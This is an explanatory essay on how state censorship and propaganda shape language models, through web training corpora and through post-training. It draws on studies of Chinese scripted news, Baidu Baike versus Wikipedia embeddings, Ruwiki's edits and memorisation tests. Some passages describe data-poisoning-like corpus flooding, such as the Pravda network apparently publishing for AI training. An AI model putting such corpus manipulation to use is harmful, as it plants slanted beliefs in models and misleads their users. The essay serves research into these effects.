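# How state-shaped text corpora transmit political values into language models

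## Two ways a government can shape a model's political answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large collection of documents taken mostly from the public web. People ask these models political questions in many languages, and governments can influence the answers in two ways. They can change the text a model learns from, or they can require its developer to train it to refuse certain questions or answer them in approved terms. Most of the evidence on both methods is about China, with some about Russia and a growing amount about other countries.

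### From web page to answer

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied by automated programs. By February 2024 it held text from more than 250 billion pages, according to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Raw pages contain a lot of spam and repetition, so developers filter them. The Latvian company Tilde, for example, dropped pages from blacklisted addresses, cut repeated lines, and discarded documents that failed simple checks, such as a minimum length of 50 words (*TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026).

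The text that remains goes into pretraining. For each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably hold a conversation. In post-training, the developer teaches it to converse by training it on sample dialogues, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then rewarding it for good responses. The model also learns at this stage which requests to decline.

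Few developers publish every step of training, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, did so for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages on selected material. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and post-training took about nine more. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of the pretraining total. Nobody reads all the pretraining data, but a developer assembles the post-training set on purpose, and it is the last data to shape how the model behaves.

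The company that runs the chatbot may then add its own filter. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues) examined the traffic between five Chinese services and their users' machines. It found services blocking users' questions, the models' output and search results. Sometimes the service hid a nearly complete answer that had already reached the user's machine. Anyone who tests a model through its public website may therefore mistake a filter for something the model learned.

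### What a state can do to text

A government can alter the web long before a developer copies it to train a model. In testimony to the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, the political scientist Margaret Roberts divided Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is punishment that leads people to censor themselves, friction makes information harder to find and spread, and flooding distracts people from information or dilutes it.

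Flooding has the most visible effect on a corpus. China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party organ that oversees the media, sends newspapers articles that they must print. Waight, Yuan, Roberts and Stewart (2025), in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, call these articles scripted propaganda and identify them by looking for near-identical articles published on the same day in at least ten of 46 newspapers. They checked this pattern against more than 1,000 leaked directives. According to a Stanford summary of the work, SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, such articles filled 6.7% of party papers' front pages in 2012 and 20.3% in 2021. Commercial papers print them too, so a developer who excluded only government websites would still collect many copies.

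State news is also usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block crawlers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) sorted state-funded and state-run outlets in English web crawls into editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, and controlled ones. Controlled outlets' share of these state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last and steepest part of the rise to independent outlets opting out of crawling. Both kinds of state media together made up only 0.19% of all pages in 2025.

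A government can also shape a corpus by removing text. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Much criticism of the government survived, so the gaps in a censored corpus may not be where an outsider would expect. Those gaps may also have become harder to find. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the large platforms have moved from deleting posts afterwards to suppressing them in advance with AI tools, and researchers can't download posts that never appear.

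Blocking is less direct, since foreign crawlers can still read a site that China blocks. But people in China can no longer easily write for the site or quote it, and it tends to grow more slowly than its approved rivals. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), Roberts says the government also reorders search results. The China Media Project reports that in 2025 the internet regulator renewed its list of approved news sources, which is meant to curb the sharing of reports from any other source.

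A government can also shape a model's answers by deterring people from writing certain views. Since March 2022, Russian law has made public opposition to the war in Ukraine a crime, with sentences of up to 15 years. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian-language pages on the war therefore reflect the suppression of other views more than any natural consensus.

Flooding slants an account in the government's favour, while deletion, blocking and fear cause facts to be omitted. For *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China, once in the simplified characters of the mainland and once in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The traditional-character answer described surveillance, mass detention and international condemnation. The simplified-character answer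 covered language, farming, music and festivals, and ended with a mention of "tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han Chinese. A reader who checked each sentence of the simplified-character answer could still miss what it left out.

A government can both limit coverage of a subject and script the coverage that remains. According to SCCEI, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak, 708 Chinese newspapers combined published fewer than 50 articles a day on the disease, nearly all of them scripted.

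### The corpus route and the post-training route

Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argue that censorship and propaganda make the text of an authoritarian country more uniform, and that because developers in democracies train on that text, the institutions of one country affect the AI products of another. Text from open societies also helps authoritarian governments build AI for repression. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, explains that a program that detects subversive posts needs examples of them, and a censored internet has few. He also gives a reason to expect the problem to be worst in languages such as Chinese and Russian, since by his figures more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia. Later writing, including Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, often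 uses "authoritarian data problem" more narrowly to mean the autocrat's own difficulty that the more a state represses speech, the less its data reveals about what citizens think.

The corpus route is political influence through the composition of the training text. The government needs no power over the developer, who may be in another country and unaware of the influence. Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, but note that it can work without intent. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they write that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. Russia may be an exception. Bergmanis and colleagues cite investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024,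 apparently more for AI training than for human readers.

Political influence can also enter a model during post-training, when the developer trains it what to say and what to refuse. The developer does this either under outside pressure or by its own choice. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". American companies also adjust political answers, without any such rule, so an adjustment alone does not show that a government was behind it.

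Filtering falls between the two, because a government can influence the corpus through the developer. EU sanctions ban the distribution of several Russian state outlets, and Bergmanis and colleagues treated removing those sites from their corpus as a legal obligation. They also chose to remove about 5% of the remaining Russian documents, in clusters on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics, which they concede risks losing social and cultural nuance.

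### One question by both routes

Suppose a dam in a fictional country collapsed in 1988 after the government ignored an inspector's warning, and officials have always blamed record rainfall. A user asks a model what caused the collapse.

Take the corpus route first, and suppose that the web holds 40 documents on the subject, 20 blaming the rain and 20 the ignored warning. Let *q* be the share that blame the rain and *p* the probability that the model gives to that explanation. Pretraining pushes the model to minimise its average error,

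−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The model starts at 50%. If the government now has 160 newspapers print its version, *q* becomes 180/200, or 90%. If censors instead delete 18 of the 20 critical documents, *q* becomes 20/22, or about 91%. In this simplified case 18 deletions do the work of 160 additions. Either way the user will usually get a slanted answer: unprecedented rain broke the dam, and the army rescued thousands.

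If the censors delete all 20, and the story doesn't survive in any other language, the model cannot report the warning because its training data never included it. The user might then read an account that gives the date, the rainfall and the death toll accurately but leaves out the inspector.

A government can also influence post-training while leaving the corpus unchanged. In this case, the base model has been trained on both explanations and can give either. When a regulator objects, the developer adds a few hundred post-training examples in which questions about the dam receive a polite apology, and the model then refuses to answer such questions. The developer could equally write examples that repeat the official account, and the model would give an answer that looks just like the one from the flooded corpus. Examples that leave out the inspector would reproduce the third answer. Only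 the refusal reveals much about which method was used, since ordinary web pages seldom follow a question with an apology.

### Telling the routes apart

Because the wording of an answer rarely settles the matter, researchers look for patterns across many questions and models.

| Test | Corpus route predicts | Post-training route predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the effect follow the question's language or the developer's country? | The language, whoever built the model | The developer's country, in every language |
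| Is it present in the base model? | Yes | No |
| Does it stop at a list of sensitive topics? | No, it fades into neighbouring topics | Yes, with a sharp edge |
| Did it begin when a rule took effect? | No, it drifts as the web changes | Yes, in models released under the rule |
| Does the suppressed knowledge survive inside the model? | Not where the corpus lacked it | Yes |

The language test relies on models' tendency to draw most heavily on text in the language of the question. But that text includes more than government output. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese writing free of state influence might still be warmer towards China than English writing is. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, lists two further causes unrelated to censorship: mainland China has about 60 times Taiwan's population, and Taiwanese copyright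 law exposes developers to criminal liability if they train on local content without permission.

Waight and colleagues compared Chinese-language answers and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than OpenAI's GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts. The language of the question cannot explain that gap, but a different mix of pretraining text could. The evidence on refusals points more clearly to post-training. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares responses to 145 political questions and finds that refusal rates depend more on where a model comes from than on the language of the question, with smaller gaps on less sensitive questions. But every model refused more often in Chinese, so both pretraining text and post-training may well influence the same model.

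The most direct test is to examine the base model, if the developer has released one. Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so the same question must be handled differently before and after post-training. The two stages have also become less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of base-model training.

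If a model's answers change sharply at sensitive topics, the cause could be a list of restricted topics or the training text, because government scripts cluster on those topics as well. By SCCEI's count, these scripts make up 40.6% of newspaper articles on diplomacy and 4.1% of those on everyday livelihood issues. The date of a change can also mislead, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, size and training method at once, and its developer may have acted before a rule came into force. Web text doesn't always change gradually either. Li and colleagues found abrupt jumps in the controlled share of state-media pages in 2016 and 2024.

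*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* shows that several techniques draw more truthful answers out of censored Chinese models, so post-training had hidden at least some facts without erasing them. The corpus may still contribute to the slant, because a model can learn from English pages what censors removed from Chinese ones and still give a slanted answer in Chinese. When every technique fails, the model may lack the fact, or the researchers may not have found the right way to ask.

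## Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia: what a model learns from each

Chinese Wikipedia has a much larger rival, Baidu Baike, which the search company Baidu runs under Chinese censorship rules. Volunteers write both encyclopedias, and developers train language models on both. *Training Data for Large Language Model* (2024), a Chinese survey, names them as the two main sources of encyclopedia text, and *YuLan* (2024) describes using both to train the open model YuLan. Because the two cover many of the same subjects, researchers could use them to study how training text passes political values to models even before chatbots were common.

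### How the encyclopedias grew apart

Chinese Wikipedia opened in 2001, and China blocked it on and off in its early years. After 2008 the censors mostly blocked single pages, such as those on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. To do that they had to see which page a user was requesting, which encryption hides. On 19 May 2015, as Wikipedia was moving all its traffic to encryption, the censors blocked the entire Chinese edition. They later blocked the other languages too.

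Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced Chinese Wikipedia's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. A block can also discourage writers who still have access. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that after a 2005 block, contributors who were not blocked cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. They attribute the drop to people getting less social benefit from writing for a smaller group.

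Baidu Baike opened in 2006. By October 2019 it had over 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Baidu built an encyclopedia with 16 times more Chinese entries*. China's blocking of Wikipedia explains only part of this gap. *Who's the Boss?* (2013), from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies internet censorship, counted over 5 million entries on Baidu Baike and roughly 700,000 on Chinese Wikipedia two years before the full block. It suggested that Baidu's dominance of Chinese web search may have mattered more than the blocking. Baidu also gives contributors points they can exchange for prizes. The South China Morning Post interviewed a K-pop fan from Inner Mongolia who had edited more than 30,000 entries and could spend her points on items such as an iPhone.

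Chinese Wikipedia publishes edits at once and lets editors stay anonymous. Baidu Baike requires editors to register their real names and reviews every edit before publishing it. On pages about national leaders, other political figures, political information and the military, its editors may cite only government outlets, such as the news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This rule brings the state media's version of events into text that volunteers write.

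Yang and Roberts list subjects that have no page on Baidu Baike, including the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 crackdown), the Democracy Wall movement, and the activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi. When they tried to create pages on the 1989 movement and on Wu'erkaixi, the site automatically returned an error.

Other pages exist but are short. In 2013 the Chinese Wikipedia article on the dissident artist Ai Weiwei had over 20,000 characters, while Baidu Baike's had 2,000. Yet across Citizen Lab's sample, Baidu Baike's articles were longer, averaging 12,679 characters against 8,174. Citizen Lab did not treat every such gap as censorship. Most of Chinese Wikipedia's editors live outside the mainland, in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere, and may take more interest in Ai. Even when someone has suppressed a subject, an outsider can't easily tell whether the government, the company or a cautious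 volunteer did it.

### Turning associations into numbers

Yang and Roberts examined whether these differences would carry over into software trained on each encyclopedia. They used word embeddings, which were a standard component of language software before today's large models. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Word2Vec, the method they used, starts with random vectors and adjusts them as it works through a corpus, so that each word's vector better predicts the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with arrows that point in similar directions, so "purse" lands closer to "handbag" than to "airplane".

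The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, and that in both encyclopedias, A and B, "stability" is (1, 0) and "chaos" is (0, 1). In A, "democracy" is (4, 3). This vector has length 5, so its similarity is 4/5, or 0.8, to "stability" and 3/5, or 0.6, to "chaos". Subtracting the second from the first gives "democracy" a score of +0.2. In B, "democracy" is (3, 4), so the similarities are reversed and the score is −0.2. The score is 0.4 lower in B because B associates democracy less with stability and more with chaos than A does.

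Yang and Roberts did the same with many words at once. For a target word *t*, a list of positive words *P* and a list of negative words *N*, the score is

*s*(*t*) = average of cos(*t*, *p*) over *P* − average of cos(*t*, *n*) over *N*.

They averaged the scores of all the target words on a subject, subtracted the Wikipedia average from the Baidu Baike average and divided by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size. In the example, a standard deviation of 0.5 would give an effect size of −0.4/0.5, or −0.8. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffled which encyclopedia each score came from and counted how often the shuffled data gave a bigger difference.

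The embeddings came from another research group, which had applied the same method to each encyclopedia and to *People's Daily* articles from 1947 to 2016. Each vector had 300 numbers. Yang and Roberts used the newspaper as a benchmark for the government's own language.

For most subjects, three native Chinese speakers agreed on one representative word, such as "election". The researchers then collected the 50 nearest words in each encyclopedia's embedding and kept those that fitted the subject, dropping terms such as "Japanese Diet". For historical events and for people the Party denounces, they used names. This procedure made it harder for them to pick words that would confirm what they expected.

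The researchers scored every target word against two sets of attribute words. The first set had 16 words for stability and prosperity and 16 for turmoil and decline. It came from research on Party propaganda, which presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracy as chaotic and declining. The second set was a Chinese dictionary of positive and negative words not specific to politics.

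Cosine similarity depends on where an embedding is centred, which can differ between embeddings. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding 10 to every number gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are the same distance apart but have a similarity of about 0.995. Yang and Roberts therefore standardised each of the 300 axes by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They also dropped words that did not appear in both embeddings, which removed six target words.

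### What the two encyclopedias associate with democracy and the Party

In the table below, a negative number means the associations are less favourable in Baidu Baike than in Chinese Wikipedia. An asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less in the direction Yang and Roberts expected.

| Subject | Expected sign | Propaganda words | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | − | −0.62* | 0.06 |
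| Democracy | − | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Elections | − | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action | − | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| People the Party denounces | − | −0.91* | 0.50 |
| Social control | + | 0.70* | 0.68* |
| Surveillance | + | 0.09 | 0.73* |
| The Communist Party | + | 1.05* | 1.39* |
| Historical events | + | 0.14 | 0.27* |
| Leaders the Party honours | + | 0.59* | 1.17* |

Eighteen of the 20 numbers have the expected sign, and 14 are statistically significant. The biggest gaps are for the Party, though that subject had only eight target words. For freedom and collective action, Baidu Baike's associations are clearly more negative than Chinese Wikipedia's when measured with the propaganda words, but not with the general dictionary. Baidu Baike associates protest more strongly with instability but doesn't otherwise present it much more negatively.

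The results for people whom the Party denounces were unexpected. Baidu Baike is much more negative about them than Chinese Wikipedia when measured with the propaganda words, but more favorable when measured with the general dictionary. Yang and Roberts think that censorship left too little text about these people on Baidu Baike for their names to acquire strong associations. Two thirds of the 18 people they checked had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia, although Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller.

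However, a shortage of text would explain a noisy result better than a reversed one, and the p-value of 0.99 in the expected direction suggests a real difference in the opposite direction. This may be partly because embeddings reflect the words around a name, not the author's sympathies, and even an article that defends a dissident may describe arrests, beatings and prison. The list also mixes dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo with Jiang Qing and the rest of the Gang of Four, whom few encyclopedias would praise.

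The historical events are similarly mixed. The Long March, which the Party celebrates, is on the same list as the Cultural Revolution and the 1989 movement, and this may help explain why the effect is small.

The *People's Daily* differed from Chinese Wikipedia in much the same way as Baidu Baike did. It was more favourable to the Party (1.39 on the propaganda words and 1.22 in the general dictionary) and less favourable to democracy (−0.40 and −0.97). Baidu Baike, though written by volunteers, thus had similar political associations to the Party's newspaper. This may be because the newspaper was one of the few sources the volunteers could cite on sensitive pages. Ordinary mainland usage could also account for some of the similarity.

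### From associations to predictions

Yang and Roberts tested whether differences between the vectors affect the output of programs that label news headlines as positive or negative, a task with uses in news recommendation and financial analysis. They took about 5,000 headlines from a Chinese news platform and had people label them. They then trained three types of classifier on these examples, ranging from a simple statistical method called Naive Bayes to a small neural network. Within each type, only the source of the word vectors varied: Baidu Baike, Chinese Wikipedia or the *People's Daily*.

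The test set consisted of over 12,000 headlines from Google News that contained the target words. The neural network agreed with the human labels 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so the choice of encyclopedia made almost no difference to overall accuracy. A developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a political difference.

The Baidu Baike versions were more likely than the Wikipedia versions to mislabel headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action as negative, and headlines about honoured leaders as positive. In one headline, Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan did. Human readers and the Wikipedia version of the Naive Bayes classifier labelled it positive, but the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative.

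Chinese Wikipedia's vectors led to errors in the other direction. One headline asked whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture, and human readers labelled it negative. The Baidu Baike version also labelled it negative, but the Wikipedia version labelled it positive, apparently because its vectors gave "freedom" such positive associations. Neither encyclopedia is a neutral baseline, and Yang and Roberts ask what an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance would look like.

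The effects were modest, and they shrank as the classifiers improved. On headlines about freedom, the average gap between the two versions was −0.13 for Naive Bayes and −0.04 for the neural network. The neural network's gap on elections could easily have been due to chance. The classifiers showed no consistent difference on headlines about the Party, social control, surveillance and historical events, where Yang and Roberts had expected Baidu Baike's vectors to produce more positive labels. The large gap in associations with the Party therefore had little effect on the labels.

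### What carries over to chat models

These experiments predate the current generation of AI. A Word2Vec embedding gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in, and cannot answer or refuse questions. A modern model represents a word differently in each context, learns from a far wider range of text and then goes through post-training. Yang and Roberts thought newer pretrained models would probably pick up the same differences, but did not test any.

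Yang and Roberts did not isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopedias also differ in size, subject matter and where their editors live. Censorship influences some of these differences too, since it affects who becomes an editor, what editors know and what they are willing to write. Yang and Roberts describe Chinese Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, which they acknowledge nobody can observe.

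Later research supports parts of their argument. Li and colleagues cite 2023 work on newer language models, which found that political biases in the training text affected how the models detected hate speech and misinformation. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "censorship bias" for the bias a model learns from text shaped by deletion, alteration and self-censorship. They trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles, then tested it on news. According to Lantern, an online collection of research findings, it labelled 93% of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of the *New York Times*'s Chinese articles as uncensored.

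This suggests that the classifier had detected something broader than the two encyclopedias' house styles, although a newspaper in New York and one in Beijing differ in more than censorship. Ahmed and colleagues then applied the classifier and other measures to answers from seven chat models made by American companies. According to Lantern's summary, every model showed signs of censorship bias on at least one measure when the researchers asked questions in simplified rather than traditional characters.

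That test depends on mainland text and other Chinese text using different characters, and developers do not always preserve the difference. *YuLan*'s developers converted all of Chinese Wikipedia to simplified characters before training, so their model was trained on censored and uncensored articles in the same script. Comparing scripts might therefore miss some of Baidu Baike's influence. The developers also took Baidu Baike from a copy that a third party had collected in 2020, because Baidu blocks crawlers. Baidu has little control over who trains on such a copy once it circulates.

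In early 2026 Baidu launched BaiduWiki, an international edition of Baidu Baike, with over a million articles that it had translated with the help of AI into English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese. A developer who collects web pages in those languages could now pick up text that began as a censored Chinese article.

### Ruwiki: a copy of Russian Wikipedia with edits

A Russian case avoids much of the difficulty of comparing encyclopedias with separate histories. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of the organisation that supports Wikipedia in Russia, launched Ruwiki. It began as a fork of Russian Wikipedia, meaning a copy that then develops separately, and its editors changed the text to comply with Russian law. Because both versions start from the same articles, a researcher can see exactly which words the editors added or removed.

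Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared about 1.9 million articles on Russian Wikipedia and Ruwiki in the first months after Ruwiki's launch. They searched each article's edit history for the last version the two sites shared and compared it with Ruwiki's current text. This way, they didn't mistake later edits on Russian Wikipedia for Ruwiki's changes.

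Ruwiki's editors left 97.3% of the articles as they were. They changed 33,664, or 1.75%, and another 0.9% were missing or inaccessible. Only a little over half of the changed articles had new wording in the main text, and the rest differed in things such as formatting, references or images. But the editors concentrated on widely read articles, and the ones they changed accounted for about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. The changed articles were also more contentious, since Wikipedia's own editors had been reversing damaging edits to them at almost twice the usual rate.

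The war in Ukraine was the main subject. Of the articles with links to both Russia and Ukraine, Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5%. To sort the changes by type, Trokhymovych and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini summarise each one, turned the summaries into vectors and grouped those that lay close together. They found three groups that concerned the war:

- Territory, with 24.2% of the changed articles they classified. Editors moved occupied places from Ukraine to Russia. An article on a lake in the Dnipro delta, for example, had placed it in the Kherson region of Ukraine, and Ruwiki's version placed it in the Kherson region of Russia.
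- Terminology, with 11.2%. Editors removed words such as "invasion" and "war" and referred more vaguely to military action.
- Sanctions, with 8.2%. The article on one man, Vladimir Samokish, had said that he was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's version still listed the sanctions but left out the reason for them.

Together these groups total about 13,400 articles, or 0.7% of the encyclopedia. Many of the other changes were technical or routine. Ruwiki's editors added legal labels to articles on medicines and age warnings to articles on adult films, and corrected the broadcast times of a television quiz show. Articles on LGBT subjects made up only 0.5% of the classified changes.

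The grouping is less certain than the count of changed pages because GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, named the groups and checked whether each article belonged in its group. At first it accepted only 78% of the placements, and 1.6% of those in the LGBT group, so the researchers had it reassign the articles that didn't fit. The raw edits, which don't depend on the model's classifications, show a similar pattern. The editors most often added references to the Russian government and the administrations of occupied territories, and most often deleted references to Ukrainian government sites. They also removed mentions of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, from 2,358 articles.

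The shared starting text rules out some explanations that Yang and Roberts could not exclude, such as a difference in the volunteers who wrote the original articles. It doesn't show who decided on each change. Ruwiki's editors worked more during office hours than Wikipedia's did, which may mean that many were paid staff or that more of them lived in the same time zones. The study also left out pages that Ruwiki's editors created from scratch. A similar comparison may be possible in Chinese, since former members of a group of mainland Wikipedia editors launched Qiuwen Baike, a fork of Chinese Wikipedia, in June 2023.

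Trokhymovych and colleagues measured a change in the corpus but did not train a model on either version, so their study doesn't show how a model's answers would change. They note, however, that Medeyko has announced plans to use Ruwiki for training language models. A model trained only on Ruwiki would learn that the lake is in Russia. If a developer used both encyclopedias, the training data would include both locations, but a filter that removed near-identical pages could drop either one.

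## State media in the web data that models learn from

Encyclopedia articles are only a small part of a model's training text. In one large collection of Chinese web pages, about one document in 2,500 came from Chinese Wikipedia's site. The rest came from news sites, companies, forums, blogs and government offices, and state media text can reach a model through any of them. Researchers have measured how much there is both by comparing the wording of web pages with known state texts and by checking each page's address against a list of state outlets. For Chinese, the two methods give very different totals.

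### Matching web pages to scripted news

Waight and colleagues compared the wording of Chinese documents in CulturaX with that of two sets of state-coordinated media. CulturaX is a public collection of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, built from cleaned Common Crawl pages, and includes about 189 million Chinese documents. The first media set was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that the researchers' earlier work had traced to government scripts. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine and carries approved news. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Publicity Department. Without duplicates, the two sets came to about 622,000 texts.

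To find copied text, they split each document into every run of five consecutive words. They then calculated the cosine similarity between documents, the same measure that Yang and Roberts applied to word vectors. Here each number in a document's vector is the count of one five-word run. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the formula reduces to

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in A × runs in B).

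Take two sentences about the fictional dam:

- A: "The army rescued thousands of villagers after record rainfall broke the dam."
- B: "Officials praised soldiers because the army rescued thousands of villagers last night."

Each sentence has 12 words and therefore eight five-word runs. They share two of these, "the army rescued thousands of" and "army rescued thousands of villagers", so the similarity is 2/√(8 × 8), or 0.25. If B had "saved" instead of "rescued", the meaning would hardly change, but the similarity would be 0 because the measure only detects copied wording and the sentences would share no runs.

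Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if they scored 0.2 or above. They couldn't require identical text, because a web page also contains menus, advertisements and other stories. An article with 400 runs, pasted whole into a page with 1,600, scores only 0.5. To choose the cut-off, they had two research assistants read pairs of documents and judge whether one had copied the other or both had copied a third. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, and both percentages were higher for pairs with higher scores. The cut-off still misses some copies, because a page more than 25 times as long as an article scores below 0.2 even if it contains the whole article.

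Over 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the search term. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. However, some search terms favour official prose. To count as mentioning a plenum of the Party's Central Committee, a document had to contain the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session", and someone complaining about politics on a forum would rarely use all three.

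Most of the matched documents shared only some passages with a state text rather than reprinting it. When the assistants compared the main subjects of the two documents, they most often found that at least one had no main subject, usually because the web page combined several items. Chinese officials and journalists also use set phrases for political matters, so a county government's annual report can match a newspaper article about a different meeting. Waight and colleagues think the spread of this standard language probably explains more of the matches than script copying does.

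The 1.64% is therefore better read as a measure of how far official wording has spread than as a count of propaganda articles. A model trained on these pages learns the wording either way. Waight and colleagues regard the figure as an underestimate of state influence, because their two sets contain only some of the text that the state directs. When they repeated the search with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua and nearly 90,000 transcripts of the main evening television news, match rates were higher, even for football and the weather, because those outlets cover all kinds of news. Searching for copied text also cannot find what censors removed.

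In CulturaX, documents that match state-coordinated text are about 12 times as common as documents that match Chinese Wikipedia articles. Waight and colleagues searched the dataset for the text of about 746,000 of those articles, and 0.13% of documents matched. They also report that the state-coordinated matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to one. That comparison is less fair because it counts copies of state-coordinated text on any site but leaves out the many copies of Wikipedia text on other sites.

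### What commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues could not search it. Instead, they tested the companies' models for memorised text. A language model can reproduce some of its training data word for word, especially passages that appear many times. The researchers cite an estimate that GPT-J, an older open model, can reproduce about 1% of its training data, and that larger models memorise more.

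At such rates, a random sentence would probably fail the test even if the model had trained on it. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for phrases that models were likely to have memorised. They used lasso regression, a statistical method that picks the few features that best predict a category, to find the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending.

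To judge whether a continuation matched the real ending, the researchers counted the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and divided by the length of the longer one. They treated a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could differ in seven characters. With a stricter limit of 0.2, about half as many phrases passed.

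Waight and colleagues tested five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. On the project's website, the researchers repeated the test with models current in 2026.

These percentages mean little without a comparison, because a model might complete a phrase simply by knowing which words usually go together. The researchers therefore selected another 1,000 phrases typical of Chinese web pages with little or no overlap with state texts. Many of these were disclaimers, such as a notice that the site does not necessarily endorse the views in a reprinted article. A typical state phrase was a string of slogans about following Xi Jinping Thought and strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses". The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

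The ordinary phrases should have been easier for the models to complete. In a 5% sample of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, 44% of the ordinary phrases had only one possible ending, compared with 6.5% of the state phrases. The opening words of the median ordinary phrase also appeared 3,469 times in that sample, compared with 89 times for the median state phrase. Waight and colleagues suggest that the models memorised the state phrases because the state repeats them so much, but this is hard to reconcile with their own counts. The companies may train on a larger share of state text than CulturaX contains, or they may filter out disclaimers and similar boilerplate before training.

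A model could have learned a slogan from almost anywhere, so the researchers also tested longer passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. They found 50 cases of memorisation across all five models, 26 of them from Claude 3 Opus. They present this as proof that the training data included such texts, not as an estimate of how many it included.

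Some of these cases are weaker evidence than others. Eight of the 50 come from two condolence messages that Xi sent after an aircraft fire in Moscow and the 2020 explosion in Beirut. The messages use almost the same words, so a model that had learned one could complete the other. Three models completed a report on a 2015 interest rate cut with the correct new rates, 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits. The models must have learned those figures from some report, but not necessarily a scripted one.

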